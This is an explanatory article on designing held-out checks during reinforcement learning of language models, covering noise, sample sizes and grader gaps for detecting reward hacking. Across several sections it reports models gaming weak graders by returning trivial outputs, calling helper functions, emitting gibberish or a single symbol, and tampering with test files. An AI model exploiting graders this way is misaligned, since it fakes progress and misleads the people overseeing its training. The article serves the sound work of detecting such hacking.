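# Held-out checks during reinforcement learning runs: noise, sample size and how often to evaluate

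## What a held-out check measures during a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on the results of its own attempts. The model answers a problem, a grader scores the answer, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader is usually a program that compares the final answer with a stored solution or runs the code against a few tests. These graders use little enough compute to score millions of answers, but they make mistakes. A model can learn to collect reward from those mistakes without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward keeps rising when this happens, so the training curve looks as if the model is improving.

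A held-out check tests for the problem at intervals during the run. Each time, the developers save a copy of the model (a checkpoint), give it problems that are never used in training (the held-out set), and have a more accurate and more expensive grader mark the responses. This is the *strong grader*, which is used only for the check. The cheaper grader that supplies the reward is the *weak grader*.

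### One training step

A run repeats a cycle, called a step, hundreds or thousands of times. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this kind of training, the model samples a group of responses to each problem and the weak grader scores each response 1 or 0. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, while an advantage of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

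If two responses in a group of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure has one of about −0.58. If one pass is a real solution and the other is a trick that fools the grader, both get 1.73, and the step reinforces both.

### Correct responses, hacks and failures

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) sorts responses into three classes: correct responses, hacks (wrong responses that the weak grader accepts) and failures (wrong responses that it rejects). The average reward is the share of correct responses plus the share of hacks. If a model goes from 57% correct and 3% hacks to 52% correct and 18% hacks, its average reward rises from 60% to 70% even though it has become worse at the task.

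The same paper proves that a run's own records cannot expose such a shift. The proof compares two cases with the same weak grader, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The grader returns the same verdicts in both cases, so the problems, responses, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution, and an alarm based only on these records goes off equally often in both. The proof assumes that the weak grader never rejects a correct response. It also treats any independent judgment of correctness as outside information, so an engineer who spots gibberish while reading the responses is carrying out a small check.

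Moya and colleagues count every accepted error as a hack, which is too broad for interpreting a check. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) treat a hack as a special case of a false pass, one that involves active exploitation, such as fetching the reference solution from the internet. Ordinary false passes occur because the tests cover too little.

How easily one can tell a hack from a bug depends on the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit both the problem file and the test file. A wrong answer passes only if the model has tampered with one of these files, so every false pass is a hack. On ordinary programming problems, code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply contain a bug, so they had another model look for hard-coded test values before counting a hack.

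False passes can be common even when the model has not learned to exploit the tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps on problems with about three tests each, and compared the results with those from a suite of about a hundred tests per problem. False passes inflated the reward by 8.37 points. They reached their long-run level within the first steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong programs. The larger suite can also be wrong. When Zhang audited the 2,821 rewarded cases, only about 48% were actually wrong code.

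A check reports the *grader gap*, which is the weak grader's pass rate minus the strong grader's pass rate on the same responses. It equals the share of responses that only the weak grader passes, minus the share that only the strong grader passes. The gap can hide hacking because weak graders also reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based mathematics graders reject 14% of correct answers on average, for instance an answer of 45° where the stored solution is π/4. If a model hacks on 5% of its responses and the weak grader wrongly rejects another 5%, the gap is zero. Recording both verdicts on each response, and not only the two pass rates, keeps these errors from cancelling out and requires no extra grading.

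Published hack rates also depend on which responses are in the denominator. Khalifa and colleagues report a hack rate of 0.41 for one coding model on a standard benchmark, but they count only the responses that passed the visible tests. If half of all responses passed, the hack rate over all responses would be about 0.2.

### Two gaps that look alike

A training reward of 80% beside a held-out score of 55% can have two quite different causes. The model may have fitted the training problems too closely and do worse on new ones under the same grader, which is poor generalisation. Or it may pass the weak grader just as often on new problems, with a strong grader rejecting much of the work, which is the grader gap. Two invented runs show each without the other:

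| | Training problems, weak grader | Held-out problems, weak grader | Held-out problems, strong grader | Generalisation gap | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 80% | 55% | 55% | 25 points | 0 |
| Run B | 80% | 80% | 55% | 0 | 25 points |

A team that scores its held-out problems with only the weak grader sees a drop in run A and none in run B, even though run B has the faulty reward. Using new problems doesn't prevent this mistake, because a trick that exploits the grader often works on any problem. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, the main check during training applies the training judge to held-out examples. The training and held-out curves stay close, which is good evidence against overfitting but doesn't show whether the judge is reliable, a question the paper leaves open.

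*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis from MIT, describes a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets a written specification. Every five steps, the same verifier scored one response to each of 265 held-out problems. At step 430, the average reward was 0.595 in training and 0.581 on the held-out set, a gap of about 0.01. By step 500, the training reward had risen to 0.752 and the held-out reward had fallen to 0.539, a gap of 0.21.

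Those numbers favor keeping the step 430 checkpoint, but the held-out set gave full reward to some hacks, just as training did. Tan found them by reading the responses to five held-out problems that the run logged at each evaluation. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Five problems are too few to estimate a hack rate, and no strong grader scored the rest, so the size of the grader gap at step 430 is unknown.

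The gap between the pass rates on the visible tests and the full test suite can be very large. *hacktrace* (2026) lists ten coding runs at one setting, and seven of them ended in hacking, with the model passing the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems and the full test suite on under 2%. Two other runs collapsed and passed nothing under either grader. Their gap was zero, so a small gap is reassuring only if the pass rate is also decent. The size of a moderate gap doesn't establish its cause either. At another setting, the study classed a run with a gap of 25 points as honest and one with 33 points as hacking.

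### A mathematics grader that failed after 450 steps

Huang and colleagues observed a grader gap opening during a run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using 1,024 problems per step and eight responses per problem. The weak grader had two stages. A rule-based program compared each answer with the stored one, and if it found no match, a small language model checked the answer again to recover correct answers that the rules had missed. This second model was an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters in one run and a version of it that the team had fine-tuned for grading in another.

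The fine-tuned version was the better grader by the usual test. On labelled answers that the rules had not accepted, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

At each checkpoint, the team drew 1,000 queries from the training set, generated responses, and had GPT-4o mark them as the strong grader. The training reward and the GPT-4o reward stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the training reward surged, and towards the end of the run the GPT-4o reward fell steeply. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, and the fine-tuned grader accepted both. The run's best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for training with the rules alone and 57.3 with the off-the-shelf second stage. The two rewards also diverged at about step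 400 on a second mathematics dataset and at about step 200 on general science questions, where the gap reached roughly 20 points.

Since the 1,000 queries came from the training set, poor generalisation cannot explain the divergence. When the second stage was instead a model that outputs its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning, the grader resisted hacking and the two rewards never differed by more than 0.004. Two people also marked 1,000 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure that corrects for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). Those were ordinary answers rather than hacks, so the figure does not show how well GPT-4o judges gibberish, but the drop in benchmark accuracy late in the run does support its verdicts. The design cannot show how the model performed on new problems under either grader, because that would require queries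 from a held-out set.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a proxy, a learned reward model, and scored the results with a separate "gold" model. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Researchers had often seen this pattern with learned reward models before the paper measured it systematically.

### Four choices, and an example

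Designing a check involves choosing how many problems to use, how many responses to sample for each, how many steps to leave between checks, and which grader to trust, and these choices vary a good deal in practice. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports runs with a check every five steps, on held-out sets of 58 to 129 problems. At that size, a one-point change is one or two problems, which is well within the noise of a single score.

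Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked less often and used a more expensive grader for the checks. They trained models to answer medical and science questions and based the reward on a checklist of criteria for each question. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models regraded the responses to a fixed set of 300 test questions per subject. When the training grader was a cheap, weak model, its reward on these questions rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

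The panel used the same checklists as the weak grader, so it could be more accurate and still miss whatever the checklists left out. When strong judges compared responses without a checklist, they preferred those from the model before training, even in a run with a much better training grader.

The number of problems, the number of responses per problem and the interval between checks determine how many responses have to be graded. For example, checking 300 problems with one response each, every 25 steps, takes 40 checks and 12,000 graded responses over a run of 1,000 steps.

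The running example is a coding run of that length. The weak grader runs a few unit tests per problem. The strong grader runs a far larger suite and never passes a response that the weak grader fails. For now, its verdicts are treated as correct. Before any hacking starts, 2% of responses pass the weak grader but fail the strong one because they contain ordinary bugs that the few tests miss, so the grader gap starts at 2 percentage points. Zhang measured a larger baseline that was also steady over training, so a constant 2% is a mild assumption.

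Before the model learns any exploit, about 10 responses in a check of 500 will show the mismatch, though chance will sometimes make the count 5 or 15. If the model later hacks on 3% of its responses and honest bugs stay as frequent, the expected count rises from 10 to 25, which is the increase the check has to detect.

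## Where the noise in a benchmark score comes from

In the running example, the number of mismatches varies by chance from check to check, even before any hacking starts. Part of this variation is *prediction noise*, which arises because the model picks its words partly at random and so may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The rest is *data noise*, which comes from the choice of problems. Another held-out set of the same size and kind would contain some easier and some harder problems, so the score would differ even if the model answered each problem the same way every time. Researchers have measured both kinds of noise mainly on accuracy scores, but the same arithmetic applies to a grader gap.

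### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a check samples K responses to each of N problems and scores each response 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Each problem has a pass probability p, the fraction of responses that would pass if the model attempted the problem infinitely many times.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its score on a single response has variance p(1 − p). This variance is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and is highest, at 0.25, when the model solves it half the time. Averaging the scores of K independent responses divides the variance by K. The prediction variance, P, is the average of p(1 − p) over all problems of this kind.

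The pass probabilities also differ between problems. Let D be their variance, the data variance. For a problem drawn at random, the law of total variance says that the average of its K responses has variance D + P/K. The score is the mean over N such problems, and if they are independent draws, its variance is N times smaller:

variance of the score = D/N + P/(NK)

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding problems shrinks both terms, while adding responses per problem shrinks only the second.

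Suppose a model never solves 52% of problems of a certain kind, solves 36% of them half the time and always solves the other 12%. Its mean score is 0.3, with a data variance of 0.12 and a prediction variance of 0.09. On a set of 30 such problems with one response each, the variance of the score is 0.21/30 = 0.007, so the standard error is 8.4 points. Sampling 16 responses per problem reduces the variance to 0.12/30 + 0.09/480 = 0.0042, which still leaves a standard error of 6.5 points. Spreading the same 480 responses over 480 different problems would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points.

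If every check reuses the same 30 problems, the choice of problems can't move the curve from one check to the next. Only the second term does, and its standard error is 5.5 points with one response per problem and 1.4 with 16. Which figure to use depends on the question:

| Question | What varies by chance | Standard error, K = 1 | Standard error, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do on problems of this kind? | Problems and responses | 8.4 points | 6.5 points |
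| How well does it do on these 30 problems? | Responses | 5.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Did its score on these 30 change between two checkpoints? | Responses at both checkpoints | 7.7 points | 1.9 points |

Suppose the score rises from 30% to 36% between two checks with 16 responses per problem. That rise is about three times the standard error of the difference between the checks, so the model has very probably improved on these problems. However, its solve rate on such problems in general could easily differ from 36% by 6 or 7 points.

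When each response scores 0 or 1, D and P add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean score. In the example, 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.3 × 0.7. With one response per problem, the total standard error therefore depends only on the mean and the number of problems. The separate values of D and P matter when a team reuses its problems or samples several responses to each.

A team can estimate both parts from its own records if it has at least two responses per problem. If a share q of the K responses to a problem pass, then q(1 − q) × K/(K − 1) estimates p(1 − p) for that problem, and the average over problems estimates P. The variance of q across problems overestimates D by P/K, because chance alone makes the observed shares differ. In the example, two responses per problem would give an apparent data variance of about 0.165 instead of 0.12.

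This correction can be large. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) tested it on the difference between two models, using five responses per problem. Without the correction, the estimate of the data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 problems. Wang also compared two ways of estimating prediction noise: taking the standard deviation of a few whole-run scores, and averaging the variance within each problem. In a simulation with 100 problems and five runs, the whole-run estimates had about 500 times the variance of the within-problem estimates. The standard deviation of a handful of repeated runs is therefore only a rough guide to prediction noise.

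### Repeating a test on the same problems

Many published noise figures come from such repeated runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems: AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). They ran each test 20 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices. The problems stayed the same, so the differences between runs come from prediction noise, not data noise.

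They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper part of that range is too high for a standard deviation. On 30 problems with independent responses, the standard deviation of a run's score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has an even chance on every problem. On 40 problems the limit is 7.9 points. A figure of 15 points could instead be the difference between two runs' scores. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst of 20 runs typically differ by about 15 points.

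A later table in the same paper gives standard deviations over ten runs for about thirty models, and on AIME'24 they range from 0 to 8.9 points, with most between 3 and 6 and all below the ceiling. On MATH500, where the ceiling is 2.2 points, two models have standard deviations of 5.5 and 6.5 over three runs. Independent sampling can't plausibly produce values that large, so either something that affected whole runs differed between them or the figures contain an error.

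Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks. In the 30-problem example, ten runs would reduce the prediction noise from 5.5 points to 1.7, but the total standard error would fall only from 8.4 to 6.6, because the runs share the same problems. Averaging runs works well for steadying a curve, but it doesn't reduce the error from sampling only 30 problems.

Averaging over more responses doesn't remove differences caused by sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and top-p, which limits the choice to the more likely words. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1, average accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores and more variation between runs. If a team changes the temperature halfway through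 training, the scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

Hardware may have a similar effect. The same team evaluated identical models on five computing clusters, and the AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this is probably chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, five averages of ten runs each will typically span about 4 points even if the hardware has no effect. The 6-point difference might be chance, but the 8-point one is hard to explain that way. Lambert also lists batch size and how the software splits a model across chips as sources of variation. It is safest to keep all of these fixed across all checks.

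Averaging over more responses brings the noise down about as fast as the formula predicts. Lambert reproduces a table from the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The team ran 14 models three times on each benchmark, and the average standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 0.88 on IFEval (following instructions), 0.25 on MATH and 0.22 on MMLU (a large multiple-choice test). On AIME'24 it was 0.54, but each score there was already an average over 32 responses per problem. Multiplying by √32 gives about 3.1 points with one response per problem, which is at the low end of the usual range in the table by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

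The Olmo team used the same method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A single run was noisy but took little compute, so they averaged ten runs, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.29. By the same square-root rule, it would have been about 0.9 for one run.

Measurements in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) agree with these figures and show how much noise remains after heavy averaging. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to learn from the majority among its own answers, then evaluated several fixed checkpoints three times each, with 32 responses per problem. The standard deviation between evaluations was 0.7 to 1.2 points on the 30 AIME'24 problems and 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 AMC problems. With one response per problem, the AIME standard deviation would be about 4 to 7 points.

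Training raised the AIME'24 score by 12.1 points. The team calculated a 95% interval of 5.3 to 19.8 points for this gain by repeatedly resampling the 30 problems. That corresponds to a standard error of about 3.7 points, whereas the repeated evaluations suggest that prediction noise contributes only about 1.4. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 30 problems, because scores rose far more on some than on others. The model had trained on these same problems, without their answers, so the interval applies to gains on problems seen in training, not to performance on unseen ones.

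### Comparing two models on the same problems

The uncertainty of that gain is smaller than the 6 or 7 points for a single score, because both models answered the same problems. If the set happens to be easy, both scores rise, and the difference between them hardly changes. The noise that the choice of problems adds to a comparison depends on how much the difference in pass probability varies from problem to problem. This variation is often small for two checkpoints of the same run. It would be zero if training raised the pass probability of every problem by the same amount, and only prediction noise would remain.

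Wang compared every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. With one response per problem, the standard error of the difference between two models was usually close to the standard error of one model's score. It would have been about 41% larger (a factor of √2) if the models had answered separate sets of problems.

The measurements also show that prediction noise is usually the larger part of that standard error, at least at the commonly used temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

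Averaging several responses per problem is therefore far more useful for comparing models than for estimating how good one model is. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them and the analysis treats their scores as unrelated, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many responses per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

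The same method applies to training curves. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for models to fix, to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. One curve stayed above the other throughout, but every point on both curves used the same 500 problems, so the plot could not show whether the result would hold on different ones.

With one response per problem, the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) was 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, it rose to 3.5. Wang estimated the data part of the standard error at about a sixth of the prediction part. At that ratio, the formula predicts that using five responses instead of one would multiply the z-score by 2.1, to 3.6.

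Wang concludes that estimating noise from a training curve is wrong in theory but acceptable in practice when prediction noise dominates. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each model gives the same answers every time, and they get 50 and 52 right. Their curves would be flat, yet a difference of two questions is no evidence that either is better. Averaging over checkpoints also makes new problems harder to detect in a live run. If hacking began at the last of five checkpoints, the four earlier results would dilute its effect on the average.

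### From accuracy to the grader gap

A grader gap is already a paired comparison, since both graders mark the same responses. In the running example, a response counts as 1 if it passes the weak grader and fails the strong one, and 0 otherwise. With a 2% mismatch rate and one response to each of 500 problems, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or 0.6 percentage points (about 3 responses).

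Comparing the graders on the same responses is essential, which is another reason to record both verdicts on every response. Suppose the weak grader passes 60% of responses and the strong grader 58%. If a team estimated these rates from separate samples of 500 responses each, the standard error of the gap would be 3.1 points, five times as large as with paired verdicts, and the team could not distinguish a 2-point gap from noise.

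How much a team gains from sampling extra responses per problem depends on how the exploit works. Suppose a model hacks on 3% of its responses, ignoring honest bugs. If it has a 3% chance of trying the trick on every problem, all the variance is prediction variance, and going from one response per problem to 16 reduces the standard error from 0.76 points to 0.19. If the trick always works on 3% of problems and never on the others, all the variance is data variance. Further responses to the same problems then add no information, so the standard error for problems of this kind stays at 0.76 points.

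Real exploits probably fall between these extremes. Wang's finding that prediction noise usually dominates comes only from tests of correctness, and it may not hold for an exploit that needs a particular flaw in a problem's tests.

### Noise between checkpoints

The third source of variation is training. The model's weights change between checks, and its real pass rate can rise and fall without any lasting trend. Adding more problems or responses won't remove this variation, because that only makes the measurement of each checkpoint more precise.

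*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) studies this variation in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the score over a run's last few checkpoints, divided by the mean score. In the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points. The paper defines a benchmark's signal as the spread of scores between different models, and finds that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts fairly well whether a ranking of small models will hold for larger ones.

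Measuring noise across a run's final checkpoints requires no extra training, so they tested whether it could replace repeated runs. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks with noisier scores across final checkpoints also tended to vary more between those models, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other explains.) Checkpoint noise can therefore help identify unstable benchmarks without repeated runs, though the correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of noise are equally large.

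Averaging the scores of several final checkpoints also helped. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would give the better large model. On the average of 30 benchmarks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3% when they averaged checkpoints for both model sizes.

It is less clear how well this carries over to reinforcement learning. Near the end of pretraining a model changes slowly, so it is reasonable to treat scores from the last checkpoints as repeated measurements of nearly the same model. In a reinforcement learning run, a steady change over five checkpoints may be what the check is meant to detect.

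A team can separate prediction noise from real changes in the model by subtracting variances, since independent variances add. Suppose the 30-problem curve with 16 responses per problem scatters around its trend by 2.5 points. Prediction noise alone would produce 1.4 points of scatter, which leaves √(2.5² − 1.4²), or about 2.1 points, for real ups and downs in the model. If the total scatter is no larger than the prediction noise, there is no evidence that changes in the weights contribute to it.

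### Noise between training runs

Training the same model again with another seed gives a different model. The seed changes the order of the problems and the responses the model samples, and early differences can grow as the model learns from its own responses. This variance between runs adds to the sources of noise above, and evaluating a single run more carefully can't reduce it.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) present ScaleRL, a training recipe whose results they could predict from the early part of a run. Their checks use 1,000 held-out problems with 16 responses each. At a pass rate of 60%, prediction noise on such a check is at most 0.4 points, so the curve is very smooth. A second run of the same recipe could still level off at a different pass rate. To show that one recipe is better than another, the difference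 between them has to be large compared with the variation between repeated runs, and measuring that variation takes more than one run.

Estimates of that variation differ widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, rather than reinforcement learning. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a fixed test of 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The models always chose the most likely next word during the test, so sampling did not contribute to the differences.

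The paper describes the standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, but it doesn't state whether ±3.4 is a standard error or a 95% interval. The ratio is 1.3 if it is a standard error, and 2.5 if it is a 95% interval, which would make the standard error about 1.7 points. Three runs are also too few to estimate the true standard deviation precisely, and the paper's own 95% interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

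The pattern in the three scores is more informative than the ratio, because two runs agreed closely and one went wrong. The bad run scored 35.6 on logic questions, where the others scored 54.0 and 56.2, and it failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. Other measures hardly differed: all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Changing the seed can therefore affect some behaviours much more than others.

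The variation was much smaller in a set of coding runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with tests at three levels of strictness, training three seeds at each level. The loose tests contain only small inputs, so programs that are far too slow for large inputs can still earn the reward. The standard deviation of the pass rate on LiveCodeBench was about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

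The rates of different kinds of failure varied more than the pass rate. On hard problems, the larger model exceeded the time or memory limit on 17.3% of its responses after training with loose tests (standard deviation 1.3 points) and on 8.7% after training with the full tests (0.9 points). The rate of plainly wrong programs after training with the full tests had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With ten responses to each of the 123 hard problems, prediction noise could be at most 1.4 points, so the runs themselves probably differed. A grader gap measures something close to the rate of programs that pass the loose tests but are too slow, and Zheng and colleagues show that such a rate may not be stable even when the pass rate is.

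Gkountouras and colleagues also found little variation between seeds. The standard deviation of scores was 0.3 points on the AMC problems across three training runs, and 1.7 points on AIME'24 across four. Repeated evaluations of one AIME checkpoint had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and subtracting that variance leaves only about 1.2 points due to training.

Wang found that the size of the training seed's effect depends on the benchmark. Among pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, one question-answering test produced significant differences more often than expected by chance, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, produced them less often.

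Small variation across three runs does not rule out a rare failure. If one run in three goes badly wrong, as in the Greek study, three runs will all look fine 30% of the time. Hacking can be all-or-nothing in this way. In *hacktrace*, seven of the ten coding runs at one setting ended in hacking, so an average over those runs would not describe any of them well.

Whether the seed counts as noise depends on what a team wants to know. If it wants to know whether a training recipe leads to hacking, for example before using it on a larger model, each run is a single observation and the seed is a source of noise. Hacking in seven out of ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Grading ten times as many responses in each run would not narrow that interval, but adding runs would.

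A team watching one run wants to know whether the current model is hacking. The seed is part of that run's history, like its data and starting weights. If an unlucky seed led the model to an exploit, the check should raise the alarm, even if the model would have stayed honest with nine other seeds. Adding the variance between runs to the error bar would be a mistake, because it would make a real change in this model look like chance. In the running example, the error bar on the count of 10 mismatches is about 3 responses, regardless of what would have happened with other seeds.

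## How many responses are needed to detect a gap

In the running example, a check of 500 responses finds about 10 mismatches while the model is honest and about 25 once it hacks on 3% of its responses. Both counts vary by chance, so the team needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Suppose the threshold is 16 mismatches. Under the binomial distribution, an honest model has a 4.7% chance of reaching it. This is the *false-positive level*, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. A model that hacks on 3% of its responses has about a 98% chance of reaching it. This is the check's *power*, the probability that it detects a gap of a given size.

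Power falls quickly as the gap shrinks. If the model hacks on only 1% of its responses, the expected count is 15 mismatches, and the check detects the gap about 43% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 15 mismatches would raise this to 54% but would also raise the false-positive rate to 8%, so improving both rates requires a larger sample.

The *smallest detectable gap* is the smallest gap that a check detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. For this check, it is a rise of about 1.8 points, from 2% to 3.8%. A check of 500 responses that raises no alarm is weak evidence against a hack rate of 1%.

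Evaluations often have too little statistical power to reliably detect effects as small as those they report. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive language-model judges are to prompt wording, compares each measured effect with the smallest effect the comparison could detect. The measured effect was below that minimum in 10 of 24 comparisons on factuality, 13 of 20 on preference and 13 of 24 on relevance, so the paper bases its main claims on pooled results. When a test has little power, a small estimate doesn't show that the true effect is small.

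### The sample-size formula

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a difference δ between two models, A and B, that answer the same problems:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

In a held-out check, A and B can be two checkpoints of one run. The first factor, (z₁ + z₂)², depends on the error rates that the team accepts. For a false-positive rate of 5%, counting differences in either direction, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84, which makes the factor 7.85.

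The middle factor contains the two kinds of noise from the previous section. The prediction variances are σ²_A and σ²_B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per problem. The data variance of the difference, ω², is the sum of the two models' data variances minus twice their covariance. Pairing reduces the number of responses needed because of this covariance, which is large when the same problems are hard for both models.

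The difference is squared, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many problems.

The two z values are added because the true difference must exceed the significance threshold by enough to be detected reliably. A measured difference is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured value would fall below the threshold half the time by chance. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The 11 points that Wang gives for two unpaired scores on HumanEval is only the significance threshold. With those 164 problems, 80% power would require a true difference of about 15.5 points.

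Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models. Miller assumes that their scores contain no prediction noise, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller sets ω² at 1/9 and gets 969 questions, but these assumptions give 1/12, because each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24. That lowers the answer to about 730, which is still more than many benchmarks contain.

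The same slip affects Miller's example of sampling more responses per question. With 198 questions and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model, Miller finds that going from one response per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With ω² corrected, it falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. Even unlimited responses would only reduce it to 5.7 points, because there are still only 198 questions.

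A stricter false-positive level also requires more responses. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% increases the first factor from 7.85 to 17.1, so the sample must be 2.2 times as large. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences on a model's decisions that the model does not mention, and it uses a level of about 0.1% because it tests many candidate influences. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs, it can detect effects as small as about 4 to 5 points at 80% power. A team that checks one run dozens of times also needs a stricter level than 5%, but the calculations below use 5% for a single check.

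### Comparing accuracy and regrading responses

A team that wants to detect a 5-point change could measure accuracy with the strong grader at two checkpoints and compare the scores. Or it could grade one set of responses with both graders and test whether the mismatch rate has risen above its usual 2%.

For two accuracy scores near 50% on separate sets of problems, each response has a variance of 0.25. The two variances sum to 0.5, so the formula becomes n = 3.92/δ². Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 responses at each checkpoint. If both checkpoints answer the same problems, Wang's measurements suggest that the variance of the difference is typically about half as large, which halves the number of responses needed.

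The regrading test compares one measured rate with a known one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives a formula for this problem, which also arises when a factory tests whether its defect rate has risen:

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

Here p₀ is the known rate, p₁ is the rate to detect and δ is the difference between them. For a rise from 2% to 7%, the formula gives about 96 responses.

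| Change to detect | Accuracy, separate problems (responses per checkpoint) | Accuracy, same problems (responses per checkpoint) | Mismatch rate, rising from a known 2% (responses in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 195 | 30 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 | 96 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 | 233 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 | 1,750 |

Part of the saving comes from having a known baseline. If the team knew the earlier accuracy exactly, it would need only one sample, and the requirement for detecting a 5-point gap would fall from 1,570 responses to about 780. The remaining reduction, from 780 to 96, comes from the lower variance of rare events. The variance is 0.25 for an outcome with a 50% chance, but only 0.02 for a mismatch rate of 2% and 0.065 for a rate of 7%. An honest model usually produces between zero and four mismatches in 96 responses, so a count of 7 stands out. The number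 of correct responses out of 96 from a model with 50% accuracy routinely varies by 10 in either direction.

The first section described a model whose correct responses fall from 57% to 52% while its hacks rise from 3% to 18%. Detecting the drop in accuracy takes more than 1,500 responses per checkpoint when the checkpoints are tested on separate problems. If the 3% starting rate is already known, about 25 responses are enough to detect the rise in hacks.

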